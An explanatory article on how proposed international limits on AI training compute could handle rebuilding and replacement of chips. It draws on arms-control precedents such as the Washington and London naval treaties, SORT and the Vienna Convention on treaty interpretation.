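# Rules against rebuilding in limits on AI training and in arms control

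## What do limits on AI training cover, and what counts as rebuilding?

A limit on AI training is a rule that restricts the building of artificial intelligence systems, usually by restricting the computing power used to build them. Researchers have drafted several such international agreements since 2024, mainly because they worry that a much more capable system could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. As of December 2026, none binds any state. The drafts look much like arms control treaties, and they share a problem that negotiators of naval and missile treaties knew well: a party can give up everything it promised to and then rebuild it a few years later. Whether that breaks the agreement depends on what the agreement limited.

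### Training, chips and FLOP

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities. It is also the longest and most expensive stage, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains. Post-training then shapes how the model uses those abilities. Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time a chatbot replies. Developers do all of this on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training and inference mostly use the same chips, so a data centre built to answer customers' questions could also train a new model.

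The usual measure of a training run is its total count of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). For common model designs a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Roughly two of these process the token, and four work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

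Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip, so a newer chip that runs two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Drafters who use this unit need to state the precision, because two chips that are equally fast in one number format may differ in another. The unit also does not account for memory unless the drafters add it.

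*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, notes that drafters can write a compute threshold either as a total or as a processing speed. Total FLOP is speed multiplied by time, so a limit on speed alone still lets a party rebuild by running a small cluster for years. Sixteen H100s running constantly at full rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 730 days, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. A limit on the total also leaves a gap for rebuilding, because it doesn't restrict how many chips a party keeps.

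### Why training compute stands in for capability

The drafters worry about what a model can do, so MIRI would ideally base the threshold on capabilities. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. Training compute is more practical because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. It also correlates reasonably well with capability and tracks cost, and outsiders can in principle check it by monitoring the chips.

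The proxy is rough. With better data or algorithms, a smaller run can produce a stronger model than a larger one. Researchers know much less about what post-training and heavy computation at inference add than about what pretraining adds, and they still disagree about how to count FLOP in awkward cases. The field's best-known regularity, the "scaling laws" that Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020, links pretraining FLOP to a model's error in predicting text. It does not link that error to particular abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and it assumes that algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

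MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent pace is much faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ today. A fixed FLOP ceiling therefore lets capability rise, and a party can regain a lost capability without adding chips. For this reason, MIRI would pair its ceiling with restrictions on algorithm research, which is probably harder to police than hardware.

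### Four kinds of limit

A stock limit caps what a party may hold at any moment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan 315,000. MIRI's draft agreement has a similar rule, which requires any linked set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. This limits only unmonitored chips, so a party could hold millions of monitored ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include caps on chip production, which slow the growth of a stock without limiting its size.

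An activity limit bans doing something above a threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons. MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP has the same form. The superpowers kept their test sites and bombs, and an AI company would keep its chips, so a party could break either limit without rebuilding anything.

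A disposal duty requires a party to scrap, destroy or convert named items, usually by a deadline. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors who find a hidden cluster either bring it under monitoring or have it dismantled. A disposal duty by itself ends once the last item has been disposed of, and does not restrict what the party builds afterwards.

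Capability limits restrict performance, however it is achieved. In 1991 the UN Security Council barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The most prominent example for AI is a proposal OpenAI published on November 30, 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. OpenAI wants to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

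Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) puts it. In symbols,

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that hesitates evenly between ten candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. This is the error from the scaling laws in another form, so MIRI's complaint about the scaling laws carries over: someone still has to show which perplexity goes with which dangerous ability. The value also depends on the test text and on how a model cuts text into tokens, and a shared standard would have to fix both. OpenAI's proposal contains no number. On the other hand, a developer can measure perplexity while training is under way and stop, which answers part of the worry that capability tests come too late.

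Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also leans toward limiting capabilities rather than computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and let a qualified agency set the thresholds. Such a limit would cover a model that became dangerous through better algorithms, which a FLOP ceiling would miss. It would also let a company accumulate as many chips as it can buy.

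### Rebuilding, replacement and conversion

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips and agrees to scrap 80,000 of them. Rebuilding, in the plain sense, means replacing any of those 80,000. A rebuild rule is an explicit provision on whether, when and how the country may do that.

Replacement is narrower than rebuilding. Chips fail and age, and a country with 20,000 left will want to swap dead ones for new ones. A replacement rule allows this on stated conditions, for instance that inspectors see the old chip destroyed first. But if the agreement counts only chips, the country can gain computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. If each new chip runs two and a half times as fast as an H100, replacing all 20,000 gives the country 50,000 H100-equivalents without increasing its chip count. Counting in H100-equivalents prevents this but requires rating every new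 chip design.

Conversion changes an item or a facility so that it no longer counts under the limit. The country might turn some of its surplus into inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would restrict a chip's bandwidth or latency, making it harder to link many chips for one large training run. A conversion is more useful the longer it would take an engineer to undo.

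Re-accumulation is the broadest of these terms and covers any return to capacity above the limit, sudden or gradual. New construction is the most visible route, but a party could also buy chips abroad, reverse a conversion, or pool many small clusters that each fall below the threshold. It could also rent time on someone else's machines, and an inspector checking the party's own inventory would find no violation.

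Latent capacity is the factories, stored parts, skills and designs that a party could use to restore what it gave up. Very few companies have this capacity for AI hardware. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. Most countries that scrapped their chips could not make new ones and would have to buy them. Algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are information that anyone who has it can copy in minutes. MIRI's draft would also let people keep using models that predate the agreement, including those above its ceiling.

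### Breakout time and the timing condition

Breakout time is the time a party would need to go from its permitted capacity to the prohibited result. The term is familiar from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. For AI the prohibited result might be a training run of a certain size or a model with a certain ability, and the two can give very different answers. A limit is durable only if

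breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the first forbidden step until the other parties are confident enough to act on what they have seen. Response time runs from then until sanctions, pressure or force stop the project.

In a hypothetical case, breakout takes twelve months, detection takes five and response takes four, so the other parties have three months to spare. Algorithms then improve threefold while the stock of chips stays the same. If nearly all of the twelve months was training time, breakout falls to about four months. That is less than the nine months needed to detect and respond, so the condition fails even though nobody has broken a rule. If most of the twelve months would have been spent building a chip factory, the improvement matters much less.

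Detection time can also get longer, so both sides of the inequality can worsen at once. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become intractable, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings and are much more numerous.

A rebuild rule acts on this inequality indirectly. If the rule forbids the purchase of the first excess chip, inspectors can catch a violation months before any large training run starts. If the text defines that purchase as a violation, governments need not spend the response time arguing the point. A duty to dismantle factories would make breakout itself take longer. None of this helps much if inspectors cannot detect the purchase.

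### Where matters stand in December 2026

Existing laws use training compute mostly to decide which developers have legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report safety incidents, and the largest of them must also publish a safety framework. A developer that meets these duties may train a model ten times larger the next year. The Commission can restrict a risky model on the European market or withdraw it, but that power does not limit the size of training runs.

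In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text on internal controls and audits. It is voluntary, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out.

Companies have also paused voluntarily. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These are self-imposed activity limits, which the companies can lift when they like. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic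 and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei does not present the delay as a step towards a halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The United States and China have agreed to little more than a dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. His remarks, carried in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), included no limit on training or chips.

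Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear from the coverage whether the dialogue held a formal session of its own. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

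The existing restrictions on computing capacity between the two countries are one-sided. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. The United States accepted no limit on its own computing capacity in return. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

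## Does a limit forbid rebuilding if it does not say so?

Whether it does depends on the kind of limit. A stock limit that stays in force forbids a party from exceeding the ceiling again, even if the text never mentions rebuilding. A duty only to dispose of something probably doesn't forbid rebuilding it. Under an activity limit the question hardly arises, because the party keeps its capacity.

It can be hard to tell from a treaty's wording which kind of limit it contains. In the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to "reduce and limit" their strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by December 31, 2012. The limit took effect and expired on the same day, though it looks like a ceiling, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. Neither side had to destroy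 any warheads, and either could keep as many as it liked in storage. "The treaty will allow you to have as many warheads as you want," Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. SORT would have let either country put stored warheads back on missiles on January 1, 2013, but a newer treaty, New START, replaced it in 2011.

### The same bargain in four wordings

Suppose two states, A and B, each hold 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips and agree to cut to 50,000 each. Both comply by the end of year one, and inspectors confirm it. In January of year three, A orders another 30,000, and the manufacturer delivers them in September.

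| Kind of limit | Wording | A's chips after September | A's first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal duty | Each party shall scrap 50,000 chips within twelve months. | 80,000 | None |
| Stock limit | No party shall hold more than 50,000 chips at any time. | 80,000 | September, on delivery |
| Activity limit | No party shall use more than 50,000 chips in one training run. | 130,000 | None until A starts a larger run |
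| Stock limit with a rebuild rule | As in the stock limit, and no party shall order or build chips except to replace, unit for unit, chips that inspectors have seen destroyed. | 80,000 | January, on ordering |

Under the disposal duty, B cannot cite a term that A has broken. Its practical remedy is to order 30,000 chips of its own, and within a few years both states could be back at 100,000 in full compliance. They would have gained a delay, at a financial cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft agreement, puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 50,000 chips cost about $1.6 billion, which would not deter a state that badly wanted them.

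The stock limit forbids what A has done, but only from September. Before then, A may sign the order, put up the building, contract for electricity and train the technicians. If B hears of the order in February and complains, A can answer that the new chips will replace old ones, which it intends to scrap in August. B cannot disprove this until the chips arrive.

Unlike the other limits, the activity limit doesn't require anyone to scrap anything. Both states keep their 100,000 chips, and A may add 30,000 more. A could break the limit just by running a larger job on machines it already owns, perhaps after some rewiring. MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs has this weakness, and Scher and colleagues concede that the existence of the chips may make breakout time too short. They write that if the parties decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more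 to rebuild the infrastructure. They accept the shorter breakout time so that people can keep using existing models, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to compensate for it.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Both stop advancing their AI systems but keep installing computing power, which doubles every six months and so grows sixteenfold in 24 months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so either country could then do research four times as fast with the same systems. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. By month 24 it would need 5.74 months. Gan calculates that the deal stops being worth its monitoring costs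 once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the direction of the result matters more than the specific dates.

With the rebuild rule, A is in breach in January, eight months before it gains any chips. In the previous section's hypothetical case, the other parties needed nine months to detect and respond to a violation, so eight months would give B most of the time it needs. This assumes that B learns of the order soon after A places it. Requiring parties to report every order would help, because concealing an order would then be a violation even if A called the chips replacements.

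### What the law of treaties adds

When a treaty has no clause on a point, lawyers use general rules for interpreting and performing treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of these rules. It applies to written agreements between states, so it does not cover the White House Accord or the companies' voluntary pauses. China is a party to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, so in practice similar rules would govern a treaty between the two countries.

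Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith while it is in force. B could therefore reasonably complain if A met its disposal duty with 50,000 worn-out chips bought for the purpose, or ordered replacements in the same week it scrapped the originals. B would have a much weaker complaint if A bought the replacements two years later. In 1988, the International Court of Justice held in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith does not by itself create an obligation where none would otherwise exist, so B would still have to find an obligation not to rebuild in the treaty's text.

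Article 31, the main rule of interpretation, requires interpreters to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Scrap 50,000 chips" ordinarily means something a party does once. B would argue that if the preamble speaks of a lasting reduction, scrapping chips and then buying the same number back defeats the treaty's purpose. A would answer that the negotiators could have written a ceiling and chose not to. A's argument is stronger, except perhaps in an extreme case. In 1986 the same court found that American attacks on Nicaragua and a trade embargo were calculated to deprive a friendship treaty of its object and purpose. A state that rebuilt everything within weeks of scrapping it might face a similar finding.

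The outcome is much less certain if the treaty requires each party to "reduce to 50,000 chips by the end of year one". An ordinary reading could be either that a party must reach 50,000 once or that it must reach 50,000 and stay there. Adding the words "and shall not thereafter exceed" would be an easy way to settle the matter.

Under Article 31, interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and later practice that establishes their agreement on it. If both states buy new chips in year two and neither objects, A can cite this in year three as evidence that both understood rebuilding to be lawful. B therefore has reason to object to the first purchase, even a small one. The same provision lets the two states clarify a vague text by agreeing on an interpretation, without a formal amendment.

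If the meaning is still ambiguous, Article 32 allows interpreters to consult the negotiating record. SORT's record favours freedom to rebuild over an implied duty to destroy warheads. The United States' top priority was freedom of choice over the warheads it removed, and Russia gave up its earlier proposals for guaranteed destruction, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*. Negotiators who propose a rule against rebuilding and then trade it away may therefore be worse off than if they had never raised it.

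Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain, until the treaty enters into force, from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. This interval can be long. For the Washington Naval Treaty, it lasted eighteen months, from February 1922 to August 1923. Suppose A buys 40,000 extra chips during such an interval. Under a ceiling of 50,000, this only increases the number A will have to scrap, and B would struggle to show that the purchase defeats the treaty's purpose. Under a duty to scrap 50,000 chips, A ends up with 90,000 instead of 50,000, and B has a serious claim. But "defeat" is hard to prove, and a signatory can escape the duty by making clear that it will not join. Article 18 also does not cover the purchase in year three, because the treaty is already in force by then.

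A court would probably never hear the dispute between A and B, because great powers rarely let judges rule on their armaments. The legal arguments would still affect whether other governments supported sanctions and whether B's own officials thought B had a case. An argument from the preamble would be much less persuasive to both groups than a clause that explicitly banned rebuilding.

### Reasons to write the rule down

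An explicit rule should reduce disputes. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps pre-empt disputes over qualitative language. The Washington negotiators did something similar in words (*Foreign Relations of the United States*, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922). In Article XIX, Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to maintain the "status quo" in fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, and spelled out what this meant: no new bases or fortifications, and no increase in naval repair facilities or coastal defences. Customary peacetime repair and replacement of worn-out equipment remained lawful. This moved the dispute to the word "customary", but whether a new gun replaces a worn-out one is a narrower question than what the status quo is.

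Early warning is probably the larger benefit. Orders, foundations and power contracts all come before the forbidden chips, and a rebuild rule can make each of them a violation or at least something to declare. But a purchase order is much easier to hide than a data centre, and if inspectors cannot check a ban, parties that cheat can get ahead of those that comply. More rules also produce more minor violations, such as late notices, which a government that wants to leave the agreement can use as a pretext.

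Explicit rules can also cover the capacity to produce more. A ceiling on chips alone leaves a party free to build a factory that could double its holdings in a year. Negotiators of other treaties addressed this problem separately from disposal. The Washington powers banned building or acquiring new capital ships outside the replacement rules, and the chemical weapons treaty bans new weapons factories. But chip factories also make permitted goods, so limiting them would disrupt more legitimate production than limiting finished AI chips, and drafters would have to decide how much spare capacity an honest producer needs.

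### Reasons to leave it out

The simplest objection to a rule against rebuilding is that it is redundant. If A may never hold more than 50,000 chips, a clause that forbids A to rebuild past 50,000 adds nothing. The clause could even weaken other limits, because interpreters generally assume that every clause has some effect. If the treaty bans rebuilding past its ceiling on chips but has no such ban for its ceiling on chip-making machines, A can argue that the second ceiling must be weaker.

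This objection is right about the bare prohibition, which drafters can omit if they have a clear, continuing ceiling. But a rebuild rule also governs A's conduct before delivery and the conditions under which A may swap old chips for new ones below the ceiling, and the ceiling covers neither. The ceiling also ends with the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) had a term of 15 years, and that a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Most rebuild rules would lapse at the same time, but drafters can give a separate clause a different duration. Under the Washington treaty, a power at war could suspend nearly all its obligations, but the ban on turning scrapped ships back into warships was one of two that it had to keep.

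If a treaty bans building, buying and converting chips but omits renting them, a party could also argue that renting is allowed, under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (to name one thing is to exclude the others). Drafters can reduce this risk by writing a general ban and then listing the exceptions, as the Washington text does when it bans all new capital ships "constructed or acquired". Anything the drafters forgot is then more likely to be banned than allowed. The general words still have to be broad enough, and "acquired" might not cover a two-year lease.

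Rigid rules are a bigger problem for chips than they were for battleships, because chip designs change every year or two. Drafters can put the details in an annex and let a technical body revise them. In MIRI's draft, the head of such a body could change certain thresholds, including the size of cluster that needs monitoring, at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto that approval.

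Finally, a rebuild rule makes permitted use more expensive. Suppose 5 percent of A's 50,000 chips fail each year, and A must wait three months for inspectors to certify each destruction and for the replacement to arrive. On average, about 625 chips, or 1.25 percent of the total, would be out of service. MIRI's draft would add this kind of expense because it treats broken chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. A small allowance of sealed spares would prevent most of the loss. The expense would be much higher if the rule also delayed new kinds of chip that use less electricity, and spares would not reduce that added expense.

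### What a rebuild rule has to settle

Whatever the drafters decide about the arguments above, a rule that permits some rebuilding and forbids the rest has to answer seven questions.

1. How much repair may a party do before the result counts as new? For chips the line is awkward, because technicians seldom repair a failed processor. They replace the whole module. A cluster repaired in this way for five years may contain none of its original chips.

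2. When may a party replace something because it is old? The rule needs a minimum age, a date from which to count it, and an order of events. If the old chips must go first, the owner loses service during the change. If the new ones may come first, the party is above its ceiling for a while and has a lawful excuse.

3. What happens after an accidental loss? The Washington treaty allowed immediate replacement of a lost ship. A sunken battleship is hard to fake, whereas chips that A reports as burnt in a warehouse fire may be running in another building. Inspectors would need to see the remains, or the rule would have to make A bear part of the loss.

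4. Which improvements may a party make to what it keeps? Faster links between chips, or more memory, can make a cluster much better for training while its H100-equivalents stay the same.

5. Does a converted item stop counting, and may anyone convert it back? If A turns 20,000 chips into inference-only ones and they no longer count, it can buy 20,000 more. If it later reverses the conversion, it has 70,000.

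6. May a party transfer items to others, or make them for others? Instead of scrapping 50,000 chips, A could sell them to a friendly state, C, and rent them back. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so C would be free to agree. The Washington powers closed the naval version by forbidding transfers of warships to foreign navies.

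7. How much production capacity may a party keep? If chips last five years, a stock of 50,000 needs 10,000 replacements a year. A factory that makes 60,000 a year could double the stock in twelve months. MIRI's draft would let its executive council cap annual production at a level that covers ageing chips and modest expansion. With a cap of 12,000 a year, the stock could never pass 60,000, because at that size 12,000 chips would wear out every year.

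## How did the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 control rebuilding?

In November 1921 delegates from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to stop a battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. Japan's navy alone took about a third of the national budget. The treaty they signed the following February required the three largest navies to give up more than sixty ships, finished and unfinished. It also specified, in more detail than almost any later arms treaty, when each navy could build replacements, how large they could be and which ships it had to give up in exchange. Two further treaties, signed in London in 1930 and 1936, changed the rules, and little of the system was left when war broke out in 1939.

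### Ceilings and scrapping

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It defined them as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The ceilings on total tonnage were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Each ceiling is a multiple of 35,000, so the negotiators in effect allotted fifteen ships of the largest permitted size each to the United States and the British Empire, nine to Japan, and five each to France and Italy.

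The text in Foreign Relations of the United States applies these ceilings to "replacement tonnage". Each party could keep a list of named existing ships, even if their total tonnage exceeded its ceiling. Britain kept 580,450 tons at first. France kept 221,170 metric tons, although its ceiling was 177,800 metric tons. Japan kept 301,320 tons, a little below its ceiling. The three largest fleets would reach their final form only around 1942, when new ships had replaced all the old ones.

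The three largest navies had to dispose of every capital ship they were not allowed to keep, afloat or still on the slipway, in two stages. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, they had to make each ship useless for war by removing or destroying its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and either its engines or its side armour and conning tower. Within eighteen months they had to sink the ship or break it up. Each navy could keep one old capital ship at a time as a gunnery target. Because of the six-month deadline, a government that changed its mind later would have needed a long refit to return a ship to service.

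The United States stopped work on the battleship Washington two days after the signing, when the ship was 75.9 percent complete, and later towed the hull out to sea, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*. Time's *18th Mensiversary* listed 24 other American ships that the navy had scrapped and sold by the deadline. They had cost $197 million and sold for about $2.3 million. Replacing them with similar ships would have meant paying the full price again.

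### The building holiday

The parties agreed to lay down no new capital ships until November 12, 1931, ten years after the conference opened. Laying down a ship means placing its keel, the first part of the hull, on the slipway. Naval treaties usually date a ship's construction from this step because it is easy to recognize.

The holiday had several exceptions. Japan insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a new battleship with 16-inch guns. To restore the balance, the United States could finish two similar ships if it scrapped two older ones, and Britain could build two new ones if it scrapped four. France and Italy could each lay down 35,000 tons in 1927 and again in 1929. They also reserved the right to divide their tonnage among ships as they chose, within the 35,000-ton limit, according to notes to the replacement tables in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire,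 France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

Britain laid down the battleships Nelson and Rodney at the end of 1922 and finished them in 1927, two years later than scheduled in the treaty's table. A navy could use such a delay to keep its old ships longer, so the treaty required it to start disarming them within four years of laying the new keel, even if the new ship was not ready. Britain retired the four battleships that the pair replaced in late 1926, before either new ship was in service.

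A navy could immediately replace a ship lost by accident, even during the holiday, but the new ship took the place of one due later in the regular programme. The navy therefore got a replacement sooner but gained no extra tonnage. France lost the battleship France on an uncharted rock in August 1922 and laid down no new capital ship until 1932, so the right to rebuild was of little use to a navy short of money.

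### How the rules applied to one battleship

The Nevada, a battleship of 27,500 tons that entered service in 1916, was one of eighteen capital ships that the treaty let the United States keep. The navy rebuilt it from 1927 to 1930. The treaty allowed such work only for defence against aircraft and submarines, and only up to 3,000 extra tons. The Nevada received thicker deck armour and bulges, which are compartments along the hull that absorb the explosion of a torpedo. The navy also altered the mountings so that the same guns could point higher and fire further. The treaty barred most parties from changing the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of a ship's main guns, and Britain argued in the 1920s that raising their elevation broke this rule. The United States disagreed, and there was no court or commission to settle the question.

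Under the general replacement rule, a navy could lay a new ship's keel seventeen years after the old ship's completion and replace the old ship after twenty. For the Nevada, these dates were 1933 and 1936. In the American replacement table, which the online library ibiblio reproduces, a 35,000-ton ship called "G" starts in 1933 and enters service in 1936, when the Nevada and its sister ship, the Oklahoma, leave the fleet. The United States would have had to tell the other parties which ship it was replacing, when the government authorised the new one, when its keel was laid, and how large it was. The navy would have had to start disarming the Nevada by the day G was complete, finish that work within six months of that day, and sink the ship or break it up within eighteen.

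The new ship therefore came first, so a navy could have both the old and new ships for a few months. This prevented a gap in its fleet, and the overlap was short compared with the three or more years it took to build a battleship.

The United States never built G on this schedule, because in 1930 it agreed with the other parties to postpone laying all such keels until 1937. The Nevada stayed in service and was 25 years old when Japanese aircraft damaged it at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The first new American battleship, the North Carolina, had joined the fleet only that April.

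### Conversions, merchant ships and foreign orders

The ban on turning scrapped ships back into warships had one exception. To save money, each party could build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga. It declared them at 33,000 tons each, but they displaced about 36,000. The navy justified the difference with the 3,000-ton allowance for protection against air and submarine attack, which the drafters had evidently meant for modernising older ships. Japan also chose two battlecruisers, but after an earthquake wrecked one in 1923, it used the battleship Kaga instead.

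This exception probably mattered more than the drafters expected. They treated carriers as an experiment and allowed any party to replace the carriers it had in 1921 regardless of age. By 1941 the carrier was displacing the battleship as the most important warship, and two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor had been legally converted from capital ships on Japan's scrapping list.

The treaty also restricted less obvious ways of acquiring warships. In peacetime, no party could prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Shipyards could build warships for foreign governments only within the treaty's limits on size and guns, and their own government had to report the dates when the contract was signed and the keel was laid. A party at war could not take over a warship that its yards were building for another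 country, and it could not suspend this ban or the ban on reconverting scrapped ships. In August 1914, Britain had seized two battleships meant for the Ottoman navy, which became the Agincourt and the Erin. Both are on the British scrapping list of 1922.

### The London Treaty of 1930

By 1930 the holiday was nearly over, and the Depression had made new battleships even less attractive to governments. The five powers agreed to lay no replacement keels from 1931 through 1936, apart from the French and Italian tonnage already due. The Washington tables had scheduled ten keels each for the United States and Britain in those years and six for Japan, so the extension postponed 26 battleships, or about 910,000 tons. A navy that waited kept its right to replace a ship and could keep the old one in the meantime, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval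 Armament*. Britain also gave up five older capital ships, the United States three and Japan one, which left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine, the numbers scheduled for 1936 in the Washington tables.

The same three powers extended the ceilings to smaller warships:

| Tons allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
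| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Each class had its own replacement age, from 12 years for an older destroyer to 20 for a newer cruiser. A navy could lay down only enough tonnage in a "category" to fill its allowance or replace ageing ships. The text did not specify whether the two kinds of cruiser were one category or two. If they were one, a navy might have argued that it could replace worn-out light cruisers with heavy ones. The United States asked Japan and Britain in writing, and both confirmed within days that a navy could replace a cruiser only with another of the same kind.

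The treaty also let each of the three navies keep one surplus battleship for training. The owner had to remove the side armour, all but three gun turrets, and enough boilers to cut the speed to 18 knots. If a ship was kept as a target or for experiments, its owner promised not to recondition it for war, but the owner of a training ship promised only not to use it in combat. Japan kept the Hiei for training, started rebuilding it as the treaties ran out, and by 1940 had made it a fully armed battleship again. The United States and Britain never restored their training ships to the battle line. All three conversions met the treaty's terms, but they did not destroy the hulls, so each owner could later choose to reverse its conversion.

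### The escalator clause

France and Italy did not join the 1930 limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so Britain in particular worried that it might have to keep to its limits while its neighbours built freely. Article 21, which negotiators called an escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits if it believed that new construction by a country outside them materially affected its security. The party had to notify the others of the increase it needed and the reasons, but it did not have to prove its case or obtain anyone's consent. The others could then raise their own tonnage in proportion.

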